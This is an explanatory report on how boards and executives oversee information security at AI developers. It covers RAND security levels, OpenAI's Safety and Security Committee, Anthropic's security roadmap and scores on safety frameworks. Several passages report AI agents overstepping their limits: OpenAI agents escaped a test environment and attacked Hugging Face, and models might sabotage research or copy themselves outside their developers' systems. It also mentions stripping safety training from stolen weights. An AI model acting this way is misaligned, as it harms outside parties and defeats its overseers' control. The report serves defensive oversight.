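# Management oversight of information security at AI developers

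## What AI developers protect, and what oversight of security means

An AI developer is a company that trains its own large, general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Information security at such a company means keeping unauthorized people away from its models, research and internal systems. Engineers do most of the daily work. Management oversight is the role of directors and executives, who decide how much protection the company aims for and how much to spend on it, and who can hold a project back when the protection falls short. The difficulty of oversight depends on what the company holds and who wants it.

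### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. When a user types a question, the developer's computers turn the text into numbers and combine them with the weights to calculate an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the model for most purposes.

RAND, a US research organisation, focused *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on weights largely because of cost. Building a leading model from scratch takes data, good methods and a great deal of computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the computing to run them and the model's architecture (its basic layout), which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Those are 2024 prices, but the gap between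 the cost of building a model and the cost of running a stolen one is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter.

A thief who copies a model's weights can also escape the developer's restrictions. Developers monitor their customers for misuse, but they cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used. They also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy retains this training, but a thief can remove it. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recounted how his group at the non-profit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not a very capable model even then. Meta had also published its weights, so the experiment bears only on what happens after a theft.

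Weights are easier to guard than other secrets in one respect. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason. But they are hard to guard while in use. A company can keep a recipe or a master key in a safe most of the time, whereas a model in service has to answer questions at all hours, usually over the internet. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or moving between machines, but today's chips calculate with decrypted numbers, so a readable copy stays in the chips' memory for as long as the model is in training or in service. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for tamper protection around that memory and note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to defend against physical attack.

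A model's weights are also copied to several places. RAND listed five settings in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access and installation on a customer's own premises. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

### The other assets, and who wants them

Research secrets are the methods and design knowledge behind a model. RAND found in a follow-up report that they are far harder to contain than weights, because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Thiergart observed that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. A stolen method also stays useful longer than stolen weights, because it helps a rival build the next model as well as today's.

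Research infrastructure means the internal computers, code stores and test environments in which staff train and evaluate models. An intruder there can copy data and models, or do worse damage by corrupting the training data or planting a hidden flaw in a model. Thiergart thinks this danger grows as rival states catch up, because a state with comparable models gains more from sabotage than from theft. Customer data, which includes the questions and files that users send, passes through the machines that run the models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for data centres that run trained models, covers that data along with weights and algorithms. Much of what developers protect is held in a few places, and Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres that train new models as an "unprecedented concentration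 of value".

A rival can also obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the rival doesn't need to break in. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

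Potential attackers on a developer range from amateurs to criminal gangs, industrial spies and the intelligence services of large states. Some already have authorised access. Insider risk is the danger that someone with such access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach, whether on purpose or by mistake. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that this risk deserves serious effort.

The newest addition to the list is the developer's own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, often with access to the company's code and machines. In 2025, Thiergart urged developers to treat them as a new kind of insider. The draft standard of March 2026 lists models that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the company's systems as a distinct insider threat, though it does not yet contain safeguards specific to them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore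 and colleagues, 2026) also includes agents that act against the systems hosting them among the threats.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Nearly all discussion of these threats now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 in senior posts at leading AI companies and six who worked on information security for national security agencies. It listed an attack method if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had not been made public. The list has 38 attack methods in nine categories.

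The first four categories are the familiar business of hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, use somebody's stolen password, break the system that controls access, or go round it, for instance by finding a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less protected server. A fifth category covers attacks peculiar to AI, distillation among them. The other four are:

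- eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching closed networks, including reading the signals that equipment gives off
- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired

RAND stressed that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer has excellent encryption but hires carelessly, attackers still have a way in, and an executive who hears only about the encryption will not know about the weakness in hiring.

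The report then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defined a matching security level for each.

| Level | Attackers the level is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy opportunities and make a moderate effort (OC2) |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees (OC3) |
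| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year (OC4) |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5) |

RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3 upward. A company can meet every requirement of SL2 and still be vulnerable to attacks by its own staff, which RAND named as one of the biggest risks at that level. The step from SL3 to SL4 is also large. RAND asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company. The experts judged that eight routes were probably closed to the three weaker classes and open to states, so a security team that plans only against criminals may never have considered them.

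A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its attackers, while a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly" claim to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

The numbered levels are less precise than they look. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND called its lists of safeguards "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Placing a company "at SL3" is therefore a judgement on which two competent people could differ. This may change, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop on data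 centres.

### Where developers stand

RAND reported in 2024 that many organisations already had many of the safeguards in the lower levels, and that adequately protecting future models would take investment well beyond what companies were on course to make. In February of that year Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, made an informed guess that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. In spring 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, estimated that the leading companies were broadly at SL3, and that Anthropic had one SL4 safeguard in place and part of another.

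The latest published estimate is slightly less favourable. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

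Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies need to work together. OpenAI replied, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, that model security is among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

These estimates come from different people with different access, so the gap between "broadly SL3" and "just below SL3" probably means little. It matters more that none of them puts the leading developers as a group at SL4. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. A company has little reason to invent such an admission. Anthropic also said that no other leading developer had reached the required level, a claim it had an interest in making.

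Evidence on the other developers is thinner. Google DeepMind says it has implemented SL2, and xAI says its security is enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing, but neither company justified its claim. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* judges DeepMind's claim credible but SL2 too low, and xAI's claim very implausible.

A developer's security rating can also fall when its defences stay the same, because the scale measures defences against attackers, and attackers improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that recent models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If criminals obtain tools this capable, safeguards that once held off a crime syndicate may no longer do so.

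The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to work out how developers could reach the top level. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. By March 2026, about 100 people were taking part in the technical work, including security engineers from AI developers and specialists from government. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt it now.

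It plans for a threat comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its first draft standard concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place, such as special buildings, new chips and a network with no connection to the outside world. A developer therefore has to decide on them years before it has a model that needs them.

The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can deal with state attackers, and that some protections cost more than a company could justify commercially. They also disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit if companies took the advice. People from Irregular contributed to the Task Force's draft, and one of its founders co-wrote the 2024 RAND report.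 Because the scale, the research agenda and the draft standard come from overlapping groups of people, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

### Oversight, controls, practice and culture

Management oversight is a cycle in which directors and executives set a goal, fund the work, check its progress, and then correct or stop whatever falls short. RAND's levels are useful for setting the goal because a director can understand them without being an engineer. A board can debate a goal such as "Our weights should be safe from a crime syndicate or an angry employee by next summer," and later check whether it was met. Meeting the goal takes more than money. Rosen's list of what better security would require includes cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, both of which could slow research.

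Suppose the board of a developer sets that goal in January and approves the budget. In June a test shows that former contractors can still log in to a server that holds model weights. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs the security programme, learns of it and tells the chief executive. The company now has a goal, a budget and accurate information, but oversight also requires someone with authority to have the accounts closed, find out why they stayed open, and keep the next model off that server until the explanation is satisfactory. If a product launch is due the same week, keeping the model off the server will be expensive, and the decision will show whether management is willing to act on the goal despite the expense.

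Managers oversee both the technical and the human side of security. For example, an office door may have an electronic lock that opens only to staff badges. The lock is a technical control, a safeguard that hardware or software enforces automatically. Human practice is what people actually do with the door. If the badge reader is slow and staff carry equipment through all day, someone will prop the door open, and the lock will no longer keep anyone out even though it still works. Security culture is the set of shared habits and expectations around the door, such as whether the next person to pass closes it, ignores it, or feels able to tell the facilities manager that the reader is too slow.

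Each calls for a different remedy. A better lock will not help while the door is wedged open, and the effect of a stern email about wedges will not last long if the badge reader still takes ten seconds. The wedge also makes the information that reaches management misleading. The lock's log records only badges, and nobody needs a badge to walk through an open door, so an executive who reads the log will see a week with no unauthorised entries. He will learn about the fire extinguisher only if he walks past it or a member of staff tells him.

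## Who answers for security, from the board to the security team

Responsibility for security at an AI developer runs from the board down through the chief executive, the CISO, and the security team to the research and product teams whose work the security team protects. Some boards have a committee of directors who concentrate on safety. A weakness can go unfixed because nobody with authority has heard about it, or because everyone has heard about it but thinks the decision belongs to somebody else.

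OpenAI is the best-documented case, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined its structure in 2025 and wrote parts of it into agreements with the company.

### The board and its committee

A board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and answers for the organisation as a whole. At OpenAI, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds the models, and each has its own board. Under the terms that Delaware News (2025) published, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and considers this one the most important.

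Much of the detailed work at OpenAI falls to the Safety and Security Committee, which the company created on 28 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the head of security, Matt Knight, and the heads of preparedness and safety systems. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Altman and the people who ran those processes were therefore helping to review them. They knew the systems better than any outsider, which would help them draft improvements, but they were poorly placed to criticise their own decisions.

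OpenAI published the result of the review that September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee became an independent board committee, and Altman and the employees were no longer listed as members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, who had joined in June.

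OpenAI gave the new committee the power to delay a release, "along with the full board", until staff had dealt with any safety concerns. It is unclear from this wording whether the committee can delay a release if the other directors disagree. The Delaware terms of October 2025 are clearer. The committee can require safeguards, or even halt a release, when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so executives cannot secure a release just by showing that the model passed its tests. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI adds what amounts to a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

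The California memorandum also bars the committee's chair from serving as a director of the for-profit company. Kolter, the chair, can observe the company board's meetings, and he told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that his committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The arrangement keeps him at a distance from commercial decisions. He can help block a model whose protection is too weak, but he has no vote on the company's budget, so he must persuade others to pay for better protection.

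Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he too is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. This suggests he will be willing to disagree with management, although his expertise is in how models behave, and Nakasone's background is closer to network defence. The Foundation's announcement names only Kolter and Christiano as members, so the rest of the 2024 list may have changed.

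The committee gets most of its information from the people it oversees. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it receives regular technical reports, including on models already in use. OpenAI also promised regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This contact is important because executives are unlikely to be the best source of information about their own poor security decisions. OpenAI did not specify how often these meetings would happen, or whether an employee could ask for one without going through a manager.

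### Releases and internal research

The committee's most clearly defined power is over releases. Halting a launch keeps a model away from customers, but it does not protect the copies already on research machines, where a thief with access could steal them before launch.

The committee's formal remit is wide enough to cover this, since it includes model development as well as deployment and, according to the Foundation, applies "across all of OpenAI". It is less certain what the committee routinely sees. The briefings OpenAI described in 2024 concern major releases, assessments of current and future models, and monitoring after release. An experimental model that OpenAI never intends to sell could easily fall outside all of these.

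In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model meant only for internal use. Since nobody planned to release the model, no launch decision would have brought it before the committee. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its public models to all its internal evaluations.

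After the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing its review and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls and their effects. The company accepted that these controls would slow research. So the committee can examine internal research once something has gone wrong, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes it examining these evaluations beforehand, when it might have asked why the safeguards were off.

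A committee could oversee more of this work if managers had to report to it earlier, for instance when a large training run starts or when researchers want to test a powerful model with reduced safeguards. The California memorandum may already give OpenAI's committee the authority to require such reports. The extra reports would give directors more to read, and they would need their own technical staff to help them decide which experiments deserve attention.

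### The chief executive and the CISO

The chief executive sets budgets and launch dates, chooses the people who run each department, and hears their competing advice. In the earlier example, former contractors could still log in to a server holding model weights. The CISO can probably close their accounts, but keeping the next model off that server is harder, because the head of research wants to use the server and the head of product has announced a date. Unless the company has given the CISO a veto, the decision falls to the chief executive, the most junior person with authority over all three. If the disagreement never reaches the chief executive, the work will usually continue, because continuing requires no decision.

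The chief information security officer (CISO) sets security standards and receives the results of tests and investigations. How much of this reaches the chief executive depends partly on whom the CISO reports to. If the CISO reports to the head of engineering, complaints about engineering have to go through the person who runs it. Reporting directly to the chief executive avoids that problem, but the chief executive also wants launches to go ahead, so the CISO also needs a way to speak to the board.

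At OpenAI, Knight had such a route in the summer of 2024, when he sat on the committee, but he lost his seat when the committee became independent. OpenAI's promise of regular contact with the security team partly replaces that route, though a guest at a meeting has less influence over the agenda than a member. Removing employees makes a committee more independent of management, but it also removes some of the people who know where the weaknesses are.

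Even the titles at OpenAI have been unclear from outside. In autumn 2024 the company hired Dane Stuckey, previously CISO of the software company Palantir. According to Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI*, he and Knight would be co-CISOs, while Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies* calls Stuckey the CISO and Knight the head of security. This may just be loose reporting. But if two people do share the job, a board needs to know how they have divided it so that it can question the right one about a failed test.

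OpenAI's announcements about the committee do not identify the executive its head of security reports to. Anthropic publishes security goals with target dates but does not name an executive responsible for meeting them. Both companies may have settled these matters internally, but outsiders cannot check.

### The security team and the teams it protects

The security team grants and withdraws access, tests the defences and investigates alarms. It relies on monitoring systems and on colleagues who report that something looks wrong. Researchers decide what to train, which experiments to run and which safeguards to leave off during a test. Product teams decide what to build for customers and push for a release date. Many of these decisions also affect security, even if the people making them don't work in security.

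Authority becomes unclear when somebody needs to stop an experiment. An analyst who sees strange network traffic at two in the morning may not know whether it is a break-in or an ordinary evaluation. The researcher who started the job could tell, but may be asleep and has a reason to let it finish. The analyst may worry that stopping the job will destroy a week of expensive work over a false alarm.

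After the July incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives the power to stop work to people near the bottom of the chain of command, who see the problem first. If they are still unsure, they pause the work, whereas under most informal arrangements they would keep waiting. Restarting may be more contentious, because a delayed research team will push to resume, and OpenAI did not name the person who will decide.

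Employees also have to know which body to approach with a concern. OpenAI planned to take its findings on the July incident to both the committee and a Safety Advisory Group, which works under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to these two bodies and a Mission Advisory Council, describing all three as having "oversight responsibility for safety". With several overseers, a warning is less likely to depend on one person's judgement, but each body may assume that another is dealing with it.

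The letter also claims that OpenAI was still developing its policies on working with outside experts while the July investigation was under way, and that remaining staff cannot tell what the rules now permit. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and cannot establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. Their request for clear procedures is more credible because OpenAI itself had promised clearer rules in August, although those rules concerned stopping and restarting runs.

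### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

How much protection a model needs depends on what someone could do with it, so the people who test for dangerous abilities also influence the security goal. At OpenAI, the preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The company reorganised its safety staff in the summer of 2026, and what happened to the team is disputed.

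*OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Wired report from July that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. The company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would work under her as interim head of safety systems. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

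The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the story, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its responsibilities, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

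OpenAI rejected this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, by then described as head of safety. The Next Web added this reply to its article and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

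The two accounts differ less than the word "disbanded" suggests. In both, senior specialists are in charge of separate subjects, and the dispute is over whether they still form a team. The practical issue for management is who combines the specialists' findings. A model might be fairly good at both finding software flaws and working for days without supervision, and the combination could make it more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. Constantin concluded that no single team now has an overall view. By OpenAI's account Jain should have one, so a great deal depends on how much time and authority she has.

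Under the arrangement reported in July, a specialist's finding goes to Jain, then to Glaese, and then to the company's leaders, who brief the committee. Each of these managers can add context or soften the message. Putting research and safety under Glaese should let safety staff influence a model while researchers are still designing it, as Chen argued, but it also means that the executive who hears their objections wants the research to succeed. The reporting on the reorganisation contains no evidence of how this has worked in practice, so it is too early to call the new structure weaker or stronger than the old one.

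### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic has published more about its goals than about its committees. Version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared in February 2026. Alongside the policy, the company keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with dates and logs every change.

Anthropic presents the roadmap as a management tool. Many of the goals require work from departments that report to different people, and the company hopes that a public deadline will make them cooperate. It removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full text to every full-time employee, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of its directors. Those employees can therefore compare what they see at work with what the directors have read.

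In the October 2026 version, Anthropic's main security goal for 1 July 2027 is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect its weights and training from attack. It also aims to have central records of all critical development work by 1 January 2027. AI systems will search these records for signs of trouble from intruders, employees or the models.

The log is the most informative part. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It moved the staff and money to more basic improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also reported early doubts that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. In October it judged that it had broadly met the postponed goal. Staff had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow their work, but had not focused on the physical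 security these environments would need. On the same day Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its main security goal.

This is a fairly complete record of management oversight, with a goal, a choice between priorities, a reason and a result. It shows outsiders that a date slipped and that one part of the work received little attention. But Anthropic is still assessing its own work, and phrases such as "strong majority" and "broadly achieved" could describe a wide range of results. A director with the full list could ask which improvements will be left unfinished, since an attacker needs only one of those gaps.

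Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the main security goal is missing from its list of what should be ready and is not due until July. If both dates hold, Anthropic will have some of the models most worth stealing several months before it finishes the improvements meant to protect them.

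### How the safety frameworks compare

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earns 0% for a criterion it does not mention, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

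The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Governance covers decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by their own judgement of importance. Risk culture is one of six topics in a group worth a quarter of the total, so a company could probably ignore it and lose only a few points.

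| Developer | Overall | Governance | Risk treatment, including security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Of the four parts, governance has the largest gap. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Governance should be one of the easier parts to improve, because companies can borrow methods from older industries without waiting for new research. Yet the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk is zero, and only Anthropic described a comparable position in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit, which boards usually use to check what executives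 tell them.

The documents also differ in which parts of oversight they cover. Google DeepMind ties its dangerous-capability thresholds to RAND's security levels and scores 75% for stating its security goals in words. Its governance score is the lowest of the five in the table, so its framework is much better at specifying the level of protection to aim for than who must deliver it. OpenAI, by contrast, describes many safeguards for models below its highest capability level but scores only 10% for defining how much security would be sufficient, so a director could confirm that the safeguards exist and still not know which attackers they are supposed to stop.

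Meta promises to give only a few experts access to its most dangerous models, and to stop development if safeguards fail. It scores 10% for describing its security measures. xAI scores zero on that criterion, having written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". xAI also reserved the option of temporarily shutting down a system, but did not commit to doing so.

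These figures need some care, partly because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other groups rank the companies differently. For example, AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and do not apply to version 3.

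Most importantly, the study grades companies' documents, not their conduct. A company with good practices but a short framework will score badly, and a promise to hire an auditor earns credit even if the auditor is incompetent. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the customary report. OpenAI had the second-highest overall score but was still working out in August 2026 who could stop a run.

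## How leaders' understanding of security shapes spending and priorities

Security decisions depend on what the person making them believes, even when everyone at a developer knows who that person is. To approve a security budget, a chief executive has to judge who might attack, how likely they are to succeed against today's defences, how much harm a theft would do and how much a proposed safeguard would help. She then has to weigh this against other uses of the money and the engineers' time.

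A leader may make a poor decision about security because she has a false picture of the threat or relies on reports that she cannot judge. She may also fully understand the danger and decide that falling behind a competitor would be worse. A good briefing will correct a false picture, but it will not change the mind of a leader who already knows the risk and has chosen to accept it.

### A simple model of the budget

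Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published the best-known model of this choice in 2002. It starts with the chance, v, that an attacker will succeed if the company spends nothing extra on security. Each dollar of spending lowers that chance, but by less than the dollar before it. In one version of the model, the chance of a breach after spending z is

S = v / (αz + 1)

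where α measures how well the money works. If a breach would cost the company L, then spending z saves it (v − S)L on average, and the net benefit is (v − S)L − z. That benefit is greatest at the point where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

z* = (√(vLα) − 1) / α

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a one-in-five chance of losing its model weights (v = 0.2), the theft would cost it $1,000 million, and α is 0.1 per $1 million. The first $10 million of spending halves the chance of a breach, and halving it again takes another $20 million. The best budget is about $35 million, which leaves a 4.5% chance of a breach. The company could lower the chance further, but the next million would prevent less than a million of expected loss.

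Nobody at a real developer knows v or α, and security improves less smoothly than the formula implies. Spending $35 million on encryption, for example, would not reduce the risk from careless hiring. The model still illustrates how much a mistaken belief can change a budget.

### A wrong picture of the threat

Suppose the leaders of this imaginary company think the chance of theft is 2% when it is really 20%. Under the formula, they would spend about $4 million, which leaves the true chance of a breach at about 14%. Nothing in the accounts will look odd, because the budget is sensible for the threat they believe in.

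A possible real case comes from The Washington Times (2024), which interviewed the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. They had spoken to insiders at several leading developers for an inquiry coordinated with the State Department. One insider told them about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no models resembling his company's had appeared in China.

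That is a poor inference, because a government that stole a model might use it in secret, and a rival that stole a method might need a year or more to build anything with it. The official would not see a familiar-looking model at the top of a public ranking in either case.

The story passed through several people before it reached the newspaper, though, and Gladstone would not name the company. The State Department said the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Gladstone's founders also claimed that foreign thieves were routinely stealing American AI work, but the article contains no evidence for that either.

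A chief executive finds out quickly if a product fails, because customers complain, but she may hear nothing for years if security fails, because a successful theft may leave no visible trace. A year without reported incidents could therefore mean either that the defences worked or that a thief went undetected.

### Reports that directors cannot judge

Most directors rely on the CISO for their picture of the threat, and the best evidence on how well this works comes from ordinary companies. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2026) draws on 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for security and seven consultants who advise boards. Only five of the directors had ever managed cybersecurity. The researchers found some participants through others, so the sample is not random.

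Directors with and without security expertise did much the same things. They received the CISO's report and asked questions, and some brought in outside consultants. According to the experts, however, boards without expertise tended to ask "How are we doing?" or, after a breach made the news, whether it could happen to them. Both questions are reasonable, but a director who cannot understand the answer cannot follow up on it. One consultant said that anybody can find a first question in a beginner's guide, and that the valuable questions are follow-ups to what the CISO has just said.

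Boards that lacked expertise also relied on the CISO to teach them the subject and to tell them how much risk was reasonable. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask. The researchers call this circular governance, because the person being supervised sets the terms of the supervision.

One director without a security background volunteered to meet the security executives every two months but found the meetings overwhelming. The company's chief information officer, who runs its computer systems, regarded them as three or four hours of training for the director. At another company, a director who had worked in security asked for an independent review. When colleagues asked what the concern was, the director said there was no way to tell without looking. The chief information security officer later admitted that the review would not have happened without the director, and that it had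 forced the security team to work out how good its defences were.

CISOs may also filter bad news out of their reports to the board. Most of the directors without expertise doubted this, but most of the executives and consultants thought that some CISOs did it. One CISO recalled a former boss's standing instruction to present performance "in the best possible light". The researchers then surveyed 33 more CISOs, whose median guess was that 40% of their profession filtered reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. Only 2% of the people invited replied, and they were guessing about others, so the survey is decent evidence that filtering happens but very weak evidence of how often.

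The board may be wrong about the model's α. If it approves $35 million for safeguards that work a tenth as well as it was led to expect, the chance of a breach is about 15%, but the directors believe it is 4.5%.

The two groups of directors disagreed about whether expertise changes the questions a board asks. Of the 13 inexpert directors whose views on this the researchers could classify, eight said it made no substantial difference. All five expert directors said it did, as did 12 of 13 executives and consultants. All these groups have an interest in the answer, as Lowry and colleagues acknowledge, because experts would like to think that expertise is valuable. The study is convincing about how inexpert boards behave, but it did not measure breaches, so it cannot establish that expert boards suffer fewer thefts.

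Directors' opinions of their own abilities may be unreliable. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, from a US association of company directors, found respondents more confident in their boards' ability to oversee cybersecurity. Many of the directors in the interviews who lacked expertise were confident too. Lowry and colleagues checked the shareholder documents of 1,000 US companies and found that only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related experience, while all 1,000 disclosed a financial expert.

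Many leaders of AI developers understand computers, and OpenAI's board recruited a former intelligence chief, Nakasone. That probably helps, but several of the expert interviewees warned that general technology experience is a poor substitute for security experience, because security people learn to think about systems differently. Expertise also goes out of date. In remarks published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, a director who lives in Silicon Valley and serves on several boards as the "tech and cyber guy" said he has a hard time keeping up with AI and cyber.

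### Whether expertise at the top prevents breaches

*The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found, using data from 2003 to 2008, that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach.

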